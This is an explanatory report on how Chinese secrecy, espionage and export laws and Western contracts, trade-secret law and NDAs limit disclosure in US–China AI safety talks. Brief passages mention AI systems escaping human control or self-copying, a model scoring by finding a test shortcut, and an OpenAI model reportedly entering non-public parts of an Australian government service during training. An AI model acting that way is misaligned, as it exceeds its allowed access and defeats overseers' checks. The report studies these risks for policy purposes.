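# Secrecy rules on both sides of AI safety talks between the West and China

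## The talks between the United States and China, and what there is to disclose

AI safety talks between China and Western countries are meetings at which officials, scientists and company staff discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and ways to reduce them. The dangers include cyberattacks that AI makes easier, AI help with biological weapons, and AI systems that slip out of human control. Most of the talks are between the United States and China, because companies in those two countries build most of the strongest models. (A model is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot.)

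Participants on both sides are limited in what they may say. Chinese participants face laws on state secrets, espionage and the export of technology, as well as controls on their travel. Western participants face confidentiality contracts with AI companies, export rules that cover information as well as goods, and government classification of some test results. "Western" here mostly means American, though British and European rules sometimes differ.

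### Official talks

Diplomats distinguish official talks between governments (Track 1) from unofficial talks (Track 2), where scientists, former officials and company staff meet and nobody speaks for a government.

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden, and it achieved little. By American accounts, the US delegation brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The thin exchange therefore does not prove that anyone had orders to keep quiet. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After that the official channel lapsed. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese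 experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the period from Geneva to the spring of 2026 a two-year freeze.

The thaw came when President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements. Officials in both countries had a new reason to worry because in April the American company Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Yet *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the two governments had announced few details of the dialogue.

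The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade consultations in New York. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson listed the trade subjects, including tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, but about AI said only that a dialogue had taken place. The American side disclosed slightly more. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents.

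Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. At first, even specialists could not tell what the leaders had agreed. On the 25th, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a standing dialogue and a bilateral incident channel, through which either government can warn the other about a serious event involving an AI system.

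The Chinese version followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which match almost word for word except on the forum's name and the timing of the next exchange. American officials call the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Chinese officials call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to adopt the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

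On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting of the China–US AI dialogue mechanism would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to a bulletin on a Chinese financial news site, 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the first meeting of the China–US AI dialogue mechanism be held"). On 17 November there was still no date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

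Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met two days later in Shenzhen, on the margins of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The story mentions no separate session of the dialogue.

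It is therefore unclear whether delegations held such a session in November. They may have met without announcing it. Or both governments may count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami.

### Unofficial talks

The unofficial channel is older and has been much steadier. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). It continued during the two years when the governments were not talking. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American with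 seven years' experience of such talks, discusses the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

The thirteenth round met in Dubai on 15–16 November 2025, with more than 30 participants, including Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) describes work on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers, on scenario cases, and on what each side means by "loss of control". Experts can do this work using hypothetical systems, without disclosing anything about the models their own countries are building.

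Senior scientists hold a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and later moved to Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. The meetings produce joint public statements. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval.

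"Track 1.5" talks include both serving officials and private experts. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), the third such China–US meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, included Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society (an American nonprofit), and had AI on its agenda.

### Five things a participant could disclose

Much of the information there is to disclose comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, including tests for dangerous abilities. Suppose testers want to know whether a model could break into a company's computers. They build an imitation company network, put a file on its best-protected machine, tell the model to fetch the file, and let it try twenty times. It succeeds seven times. The testers now have several kinds of information, and a rival government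 would want each for a different reason.

The *test method* covers how the testers built the network, which tools they gave the model, how long it had, and what they counted as success. A government that learns a good method can apply it to its own country's models, which makes everyone somewhat safer and does the giver little harm. It also learns what the other side fears, since people build tests for the things that worry them. Methods are what American officials have openly offered to share. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

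The *headline result*, seven out of twenty, shows how near a rival's models are to a dangerous ability and how urgently one's own networks need defending, but it is hard to interpret on its own. Seven successes against a weakly defended network may be less alarming than one against a well-defended one, and the government receiving the result cannot check either. Results also show which side is ahead. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the American companies' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and an official who thinks that way will hesitate to tell the other side how large the lead is.

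The *test questions and transcripts* would let an outside expert check the testers' work. A transcript is the full record of what the model did at each step, so the expert could see whether the testers had scored the attempts fairly, or whether the model had stumbled on a shortcut in the imitation network. But the transcript of a successful attack also shows how to carry one out, and the answer key to a biology test may itself be dangerous. Once developers have the questions, they can train a model on them, and its score is then a poor measure of its real abilities. Competitors also have a commercial reason to want the transcripts, because a weaker model can learn from a stronger one's.

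*Access to the model* means letting the other side run it. Access can range from an ordinary chat window to a version without safeguards or a copy of the weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. A government with access can run whatever tests it likes instead of relying on someone else's report. It can also look for ways around the safeguards, and if it has the weights, it has the model permanently.

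The last thing to disclose is *news of an incident*. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, has disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that anyone's individual records were involved. A foreign government would want to hear of such an incident quickly, to protect its own systems and to avoid mistaking it for a deliberate attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche stresses the danger of misreading, since the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning. Whoever gives the warning has to admit a failure and may reveal what the model was capable of.

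These items overlap. The Australian case began as a test and ended as an incident, so a full account of it would contain parts of both the method and the transcript. The published September terms cover incidents and a general exchange of views on risks and benefits, but do not mention transcripts or access to models. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, has suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Of these items, methods fit that description best.

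### Law, contract and caution

A participant may stay silent because of a law or a contract. If a statute or regulation forbids disclosure, a prosecutor or regulator can punish it, and only the state can permit it. The contract is usually a nondisclosure agreement, a promise to an employer or partner not to pass on specified information. The company can sue or dismiss a participant who breaks the agreement, and it can also release them from it.

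People often stay silent for neither reason. They hold back because the rule is vague and they don't want to be the test case, because a lawyer advised it, or because they fear for a visa, a grant or a promotion. Distrust of the other side is also enough by itself. Jeannette Chu, the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued for talks at an Asia Society event in July 2026. According to Chow's report, Chu said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", and also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese scientist who reads that has a good reason to say less at the next meeting, regardless of the secrecy law.

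Silence caused by a statute, a contract or caution looks the same to the other side. Mao Ning's reply in October could have reflected a rule, an instruction, or simply the lack of a fixed date. The cause matters to anyone who wants more openness, because only legislators can change a statute, while a company can quickly waive a contract, and caution may ease once people have clear advice and some experience of each other. Silence can also mean there is nothing to disclose, as when a company has never run the imitation-network test.

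### The assumption and the counter-claim

Two terms help in comparing the sides. *Reciprocal transparency* is an arrangement in which each side gives the other comparable information about its AI systems and their risks. An American company that publishes its test results is being transparent, and Chinese readers benefit, but the transparency is reciprocal only if the Chinese side provides comparable information in return. *Disclosure asymmetry* is a difference in how much two sides reveal, whether by law or in practice. Two countries might have similar secrecy laws while companies in one publish far more of what remains legal.

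Arguments about these talks often assume that Chinese participants are bound by secrecy while Western ones are free to speak. The counter-claim is that both sides face similar limits. Chu's case for dialogue is consistent with the assumption, since it treats China as the country that is hard to see into, but Chu's quoted remarks leave open how freely Americans may talk. Chan comes closer to the counter-claim, because the idea of avoiding sensitive details implies that both governments have some, and Chan names distrust between them as an obstacle. Neither Chu nor Chan makes either claim outright.

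Both claims are too vague to test as they stand. "Free to speak" could mean free to explain a method or free to hand over transcripts, and an American evaluator might well be able to do the first but not the second. "Mirror" could mean that the two sides' rules protect the same items, carry equally harsh penalties, or let each side share the same amount of information. If the assumption is right, Western governments already give more than they get, and it makes sense to press Beijing to loosen its rules. If the counter-claim is right, Chinese concessions alone would not produce an exchange, because the Americans would be allowed to offer little in return.

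## What Chinese law forbids researchers to share

Suppose a scientist at a Chinese laboratory has built a simulated company network, let a Chinese model attack it twenty times, and now wants to discuss the results at a meeting in Dubai. Five sets of rules could apply: the State Secrets Law, the Counter-Espionage Law, the Data Security Law, the controls on technology exports and, since July 2026, a regulation on outbound investment. None is about AI safety. Most of what the scientist might want to say is not clearly banned, but no one will confirm beforehand that it is allowed.

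### State secrets and work secrets

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the new version took effect that May. The National People's Congress' English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter with "a vital bearing on national security and interests" that officials have identified by legal procedures and that only a limited number of people may know for a given time. The law's seven categories include foreign affairs, science and technology, and anything else the national secrecy administration adds. The list is close to circular, since the science category consists of "secrets concerning science and technology". The law firm WilmerHale notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the revision kept the old definition.

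The procedural half of the definition protects researchers more than the list does. Sensitive information becomes a state secret only when someone with the authority to classify it does so. The Chinese text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) requires organisations to mark secret documents and forbids them to mark anything else as secret. On paper, then, the scientist's unmarked test log is not a state secret.

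The heads of state bodies and of organisations that handle state secrets, or staff they appoint, classify information. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels (top secret, secret and confidential), while cities can use only the lower two. Classifiers work from lists of what counts as secret in each field, which the secrecy administration draws up, alone or with the ministries, and publishes only "within the relevant scope". A researcher outside that scope may be unable to check whether a list includes, for example, the cyberattack abilities of a leading model. The implementing regulation summarised in China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) has also required each body with classification powers to keep its own list since September 2024.

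Organisations have to lean towards secrecy when in doubt. If an organisation thinks only a higher authority can classify a matter, it must protect the matter first and report it upwards at once. The 2024 revision also added a rule on data that become secret only in combination. For example, a set of test scores for every leading Chinese model might be secret even if each score would be harmless alone.

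Under article 25, the national or a provincial secrecy administration decides whether something is a state secret when this is unclear or disputed. The article lets "organs and units", meaning state bodies and organisations involved with state secrets, ask for a ruling. A scientist at a university with defence contracts could ask the university to request one, but an individual, or a private AI company with no secret work, has no stated right to a ruling. Under article 53, the same administrations also decide whether leaked material was secret once investigators have a case, so a researcher may first get an official answer during a criminal investigation.

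Lesser breaches bring disciplinary punishment and confiscation of any unlawful gains, and serious ones bring prosecution. Breaches include mentioning state secrets in private dealings or correspondence, which would cover a conversation over dinner at a conference. Despite the ban on telling foreigners, an organisation may give state secrets to a foreign body if it follows "relevant state provisions", a phrase that in 2024 replaced an explicit requirement for government approval and a nondisclosure agreement. Beijing could therefore authorise a confidential exchange of test results without changing the statute.

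Chinese law also protects *work secrets*, a category below state secrets. Article 64 defines them as information that state bodies and secret-handling organisations produce or obtain in their work, that is not a state secret, and whose leak would have "certain adverse effects". The law leaves the details to separate rules. The provision alarmed foreign businesses. The commentator Geotechnopolit, in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, thinks they overreacted because the duty falls mainly on officials, who have had to keep work secrets since the Civil Servant Law of 2005, but concedes that the new provision makes the area more ambiguous. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, warns multinationals that business data could include work secrets.

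In AI safety talks, the rules on work secrets most obviously affect a professor who advises a ministry on the official dialogue. The ministry's draft positions and the test results it commissioned could be work secrets. The professor's own university research is much less likely to qualify.

The law also restricts foreign travel by people in designated posts that involve secrets, though not by scientists in general. These staff fall into three grades, sign a secrecy pledge and need official approval to leave China. The authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. After leaving the post, staff enter a cooling-off period, during which the 2024 revision bars unauthorised foreign travel as well as unauthorised jobs. Their duty to keep the secrets continues after that period.

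### The Counter-Espionage Law

The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law made it riskier to share documents that are not marked secret. The earlier law covered state secrets and intelligence. Since 1 July 2023, espionage has also included stealing or illegally providing "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", according to the English text of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). This applies even if no spy agency is involved. The foreign party can be any overseas institution or individual, and the Chinese party can be anyone "in collusion" with it.

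The law does not define what relates to national security or interests, and it can cover material that nobody has classified. The US government's counterintelligence centre, NCSC (2023), warned that any document could therefore count, creating legal risks for academics, researchers and others. That is a rival government's reading, and the law is limited to stealing, spying, and *illegal* purchase or provision. A scientist who describes their own unclassified test can argue that they did nothing illegal. Whether that argument works depends on which other rule the authorities think the scientist broke, either in the State Secrets Law or in the export rules.

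State security officers decide whom to investigate. If the case may be criminal, the secrecy administration determines, after the event, whether the material was a state secret or intelligence. Article 38, which covers this step, does not mention the wider category of other documents, and the law has no procedure for asking in advance. For acts short of a crime, officers can impose up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about US$7,000), or a larger fine if the person made money from the act. The person can ask for an administrative review and then sue. Illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign body is a crime under article 111 of the Criminal Law. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but especially serious cases can bring life imprisonment, and article 113 allows the death penalty where the harm is particularly grave.

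Chinese law also requires every organisation to take precautions against espionage. If one doesn't, state security officers can order changes, call in its managers and issue warnings, even if nobody has leaked anything. This gives employers a reason to set stricter limits on what researchers share than the statute does.

The Ministry of State Security can also temporarily bar a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if it believes the person may harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad, even if it does not suspect them of espionage. Foreigners who come to meetings in China also face some risk. Officers on a counter-espionage assignment may examine people's electronic devices, and the ministry can deport a foreigner who breaks the law. Deportation brings a ten-year ban on returning and cannot be appealed.

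### Data, technology and training

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. It does not restrict giving data to scientists, think tanks or diplomats, or, on its face, to the government bodies that test advanced AI models, such as CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute. But CAISI and the bureau that enforces American export controls are both part of the Commerce Department, so a careful Chinese lawyer might not assume that CAISI is exempt. In serious cases, an organisation that gives such data without approval faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan, and the staff responsible face fines of up to 500,000.

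A wider limit applies to "important data", which can go to any foreign recipient only under rules that the cyberspace authority writes with other departments. The maximum fines are twice as high. The law does not define important data, and government bodies designate what counts, according to a study of Chinese export controls by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for the China Knowledge Network, a Dutch research programme. Thousands of transcripts of a model breaking into power-station software could well qualify, though a single test score probably would not.

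The main list for know-how is the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, and a restricted one needs a licence, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The commerce and science ministries decide what goes on the list, and its specific entries make it less vague than the statutes. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has 23 prohibited entries, which include rare-earth refining, satellite encryption and calligraphy paper but no AI models or ways of testing them.

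The AI entries date from 2020, when the ministries added recommendation algorithms in response to American moves against TikTok. Qiao-Franco and colleagues quote them in English as "artificial intelligence, interactive interface technologies", personalised recommendation, and speech synthesis and evaluation. The first Chinese entry covers only interactive interfaces that use AI, such as speech recognition, though the comma in the English makes it look as if it covers all AI. "Evaluation" means scoring someone's speech. None of these entries resembles the method used in the scientist's imitation-network test.

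The Export Control Law of 2020 and its 2024 regulation on dual-use items (those with civilian and military uses) are vaguer. An exporter needs a licence if they know, or should know, that a technology or data may endanger national security or interests. The 2024 regulation explicitly covers transfers through international cooperation. Under measures from 1990, transfers for scientific or technological cooperation did not count as technology exports, but a 2001 regulation dropped this exemption.

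Compliance duties still fall on "export businesses", so it is unclear, Qiao Cong-rui writes in the same study, whether a researcher who shares something for free has to comply. An exporter who applies for a licence gets something like an advance ruling, since officials review the transfer for trade policy and for technological and security risk. A scientist who is not an exporter may not know whether to apply. The catalogue sets no penalties of its own; those are in the trade laws behind it.

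The newest of the five is the Regulation on Outbound Investment, State Council Order No. 837, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 13, as translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, bars investors from transferring export-prohibited technology, services or data by sending technical staff abroad, giving cross-border technical guidance or arranging overseas training. Transferring restricted items in these ways requires authorisation. The article makes clear that the rules cover these activities, which some Chinese investors may previously have seen as a legal grey area, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

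Article 13 binds "investors", a term that includes individual residents only in connection with acquiring ownership, control or similar interests in foreign companies and assets. It is therefore much narrower than a ban on Chinese experts giving technical advice abroad, though a quick reading can suggest one. It also adds nothing to the list of technologies that may not leave China. A professor who speaks on a panel in Dubai is not acting as an investor. An engineer whose employer owns a foreign subsidiary is closer to being covered if the trip includes training the subsidiary's staff.

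The regulation also creates a security review of outbound investments, run by the planning and commerce authorities. Officials have not yet defined which investments raise national security concerns, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation*, though AI deals would generally get extra scrutiny. Investors who break the rules face civil and criminal liability, financial penalties and loss of qualifications, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). Unlike investors, scientists planning a talk have no reviewing authority to deal with.

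### Passports and travel advice

Travel controls have tightened without a matching change in the published statutes. Senior staff in state institutions must hand their passports to their *danwei* (work unit) and get its permission to go abroad, according to Ewan Smith, a public-law scholar at University College London, writing in the study by Qiao-Franco and colleagues. Since early 2025, similar controls have also reached private AI companies.

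*The Wall Street Journal* first reported that Chinese authorities had begun warning top AI entrepreneurs against traveling to the United States. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* lists the reasons: researchers might leak technical information, American companies might acquire Chinese intellectual property, and executives might be detained as diplomatic leverage. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* dates the advice to March 2025. Neither of these two articles names an official who gave it.

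That same month, staff began handing in their passports at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled its American competitors two months earlier. Smith mentions widespread reports that the rule applied to relatively junior employees.

In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the controls had spread to more private companies. The Decoder's summary names Alibaba alongside DeepSeek. Bloomberg said employers were asking top engineers and researchers for their passports because their work could give them access to information that might count as a state or commercial secret. It also said people on strategically important projects needed official permission to leave the country. The Next Web and The Decoder were both summarising Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm its report. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI, another Chinese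 developer, had commented when The Next Web published its article. The reports are plausible because they fit the older practice in state institutions, but no published order supports them.

The legal basis is uncertain too. The employers' reason resembles the State Secrets Law's exit rule, but that rule covers only people in posts that formally involve state secrets, and it does not allow refusal on the ground of a company's commercial secrets. The Counter-Espionage Law's exit ban requires the Ministry of State Security to decide each case individually. Collecting passports from a whole research team seems less formal than either. The Next Web describes the arrangement as sometimes company policy and sometimes government guidance, and says the two are hard to tell apart. A researcher whose manager asks for a passport has no official decision to appeal.

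These controls affect who can attend a meeting more than what anyone may say there. They don't apply to video calls or meetings in China, and the new ones cover company staff, while many Chinese participants in unofficial talks come from universities and research centres. But company staff are the people who know how the leading Chinese models behave in tests, so participants have less to share when they are absent.

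### Evidence of a chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet about things they could legally share, for fear that sharing them might be illegal. Vague tests, late rulings and employers with duties of their own are likely to cause this. Qiao Cong-rui argues that the missing exemption for non-commercial transfers can chill research collaboration, and NCSC's warning suggests a similar effect. Both are predictions based on legal texts, and evidence of what researchers actually do is harder to find.

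Prosecution notices and judgments are fragmentary and largely inaccessible, according to Qiao, and published accounts of cases against researchers for sending data abroad include almost nothing about the arguments or the courts' reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often ordinary scientific exchange leads to punishment. Chinese scientists also cannot learn from the cases what they may legally share, which probably makes them more careful.

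The limited survey evidence leans against a strong chilling effect. Of 65 researchers in Europe–China collaborations, 69 percent thought the Chinese government encouraged work with Europe in many or all academic fields, and 74 percent saw similar support from universities. But the sample included only people who were still collaborating, so it missed any who had withdrawn out of fear. The question was also about encouragement, not fear, and the survey was not about AI safety. A 2024 survey from the same research found some unease: 44 percent of respondents saw "scientific nationalism" in both Europe and China as a priority to address, and 39 percent ranked restoring academic freedom as the second most important remedy.

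Publication counts are harder to interpret. Between 2019 and 2022, joint papers by European and Chinese researchers increased while joint papers by American and Chinese researchers declined. If Chinese secrecy rules had been the main constraint, both should have declined. The difference suggests a cause specific to relations with the United States, possibly the US Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018, which scrutinised researchers in American universities. The figures end before the 2023 and 2024 revisions, so they cannot show the effects of those changes.

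There is almost no evidence about safety researchers in particular. The reports about passports concern executives, engineers and researchers at AI companies, and neither The Next Web nor The Decoder mentions a safety researcher, a cancelled talk or an absence from a safety meeting. Some of the people who handed in their passports may well work on safety, but that is a guess.

Attendance is easier to check, and Chinese participants have kept coming. The dialogue between Tsinghua University and Brookings met in Dubai in November 2025, eight months after the travel advice. Chinese agencies met the Asia Society in Beijing in August 2026, three months after Bloomberg's report. Chinese developers continue to publish, and Chinese scholars also write for foreign governments about Chinese controls. The Dutch foreign ministry funded the study by Qiao-Franco and colleagues, whose contributors include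 Qi Haotian of Peking University and Sun Chenghao of CISS, the Tsinghua centre behind the Brookings dialogue.

The Chinese government officially encourages such exchange. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Smith quotes in the same study, it urged governments everywhere to share more information and cooperate on technology in governing AI. A scientist who wants to attend a safety meeting can cite the initiative to a nervous employer.

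People who keep attending may still say less. Sun's chapter, written with Wang Chong of Sichuan University, presents China's export controls as a response to American ones, a position a Chinese scholar can take without contradicting the government. At the Dubai round, participants worked on scenario cases and definitions. They may have chosen such material because they feared the law or because it suited the purpose.

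## What staff of Western AI companies have agreed not to say

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company has run the same imitation-network test on an American model and has come to the same meeting in Dubai. What the engineer may say about the test log depends mostly on an employment contract, trade-secret law and whoever approves talks at the company, not on a ruling by a secrecy administration. Export rules also restrict sharing some company know-how with foreigners, even when the company consents.

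### The employment contract

A nondisclosure clause in a technology company's employment contract usually covers everything an employee learns at work that the company has not made public. For the engineer, that includes the model's score, the transcripts, the design of the imitation network, the existence of unreleased models and any mishap during testing. The usual exceptions are information that is already public, information the employee had before taking the job, and court-ordered testimony. Such clauses rarely separate safety information from commercial information, so a result that could help a foreign hospital defend its computers is usually as confidential as next year's prices.

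The duty of confidentiality normally outlasts the job. Former company staff often move to the think tanks, universities and testing bodies that send people to unofficial talks, and someone who speaks in Dubai as a scholar can still break a contract signed years earlier. Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime, but the company can sue and ask a court to forbid further disclosure.

AI companies also commonly require staff to get approval before they give a talk or publish a paper. Managers, lawyers and communications staff look for trade secrets, unannounced products and embarrassing claims, and may approve the method but remove the numbers. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its review stricter and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Prior approval suits a conference talk better than a dialogue, where the useful part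 is often the answer to an unexpected question. An engineer who has approval for only a few slides, and no lawyer there to consult, will probably say little beyond what is on them.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law also binds people, whether or not they signed anything. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The owner can sue anyone who discloses it without consent. A technique for getting a model to carry out a successful attack could well qualify, as could unpublished scores comparing a coming product with its rivals. A general account of test methods that other laboratories have already published could not qualify.

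Disclosure can also be a crime. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 sets a maximum of ten years in prison for ordinary commercial theft of trade secrets, and fifteen years and a fine of $5 million if the offender knows or intends that the theft will benefit a foreign government, "instrumentality" or agent. The act counts passing on a secret without authorisation as theft. An instrumentality can be any institution that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, which could include a Chinese state university. The act also covers what American citizens and permanent residents do abroad, so it would still apply to them at a meeting in Dubai.

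Prosecutors have used the law against conduct far more serious than a remark at dinner. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. To convict someone for talking at a safety meeting, a prosecutor would have to prove that the speaker knew the information was protected and whom it would benefit. Few prosecutors would attempt that for disclosing a test score, but a company lawyer advising staff before a trip to meet Chinese scientists will mention the possibility.

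Britain has a similar offence. Under the National Security Act 2023, disclosing a trade secret without authorisation in connection with a foreign power carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. In both countries, disclosure is not an offence if the company permits it.

### Contracts for outside testers

AI companies also hire outside organisations to test their models, often before release. These testers sign nondisclosure agreements to get access. The agreements usually cover the existence of the unreleased model, the kind of access the tester had, any weaknesses found and any internal information the company supplied. Some contracts also let the company read the report before publication.

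METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement. It said OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. None of METR's other published reports had needed such approval, it added. An outside tester given deeper access to a model may therefore be less free to describe it than one who used only the public version.

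A tester in Dubai may therefore be able to explain how it tests models in general, since the methods are its own, but may need the developer's consent to say what a particular model did. A tester that works for several companies must keep track of several sets of terms. It also has a commercial reason to say less than the terms allow, because it needs the companies to invite it back.

### The OpenAI departure agreements

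The best-documented dispute over such terms concerned *non-disparagement* clauses. Unlike nondisclosure clauses, which protect information, these forbid criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts.

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to accept nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to passages reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement barred them from criticising the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. The company could enforce it through their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

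OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling it, called this embarrassing, and said he had not known about the provision. Days later Vox published leaked documents that, according to Gizmodo, suggested Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing it.

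OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so. It also promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its exit papers and released former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A provision was mutual if OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The ordinary nondisclosure duty stayed in place, so the former staff who were released could criticise OpenAI but could not support their criticism with confidential information from inside the company.

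Less than two weeks later, on 4 June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

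The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that covered criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Even these critics of secrecy thus accepted that most technical details should stay confidential, and that staff should try a proper channel first where one existed.

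Lawyers for a separate group of anonymous whistleblowers wrote on 1 July to Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to follow up a formal complaint. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The lawyers asked the commissioners to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review its attempts to fix them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office passed the letter to the press, saw a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers in OpenAI's practices, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

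In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team had rushed the tests of the company's new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date in May. A foreign government would want to know this before relying on a company's test results, and the Post learned it from insiders who had much to lose by talking.

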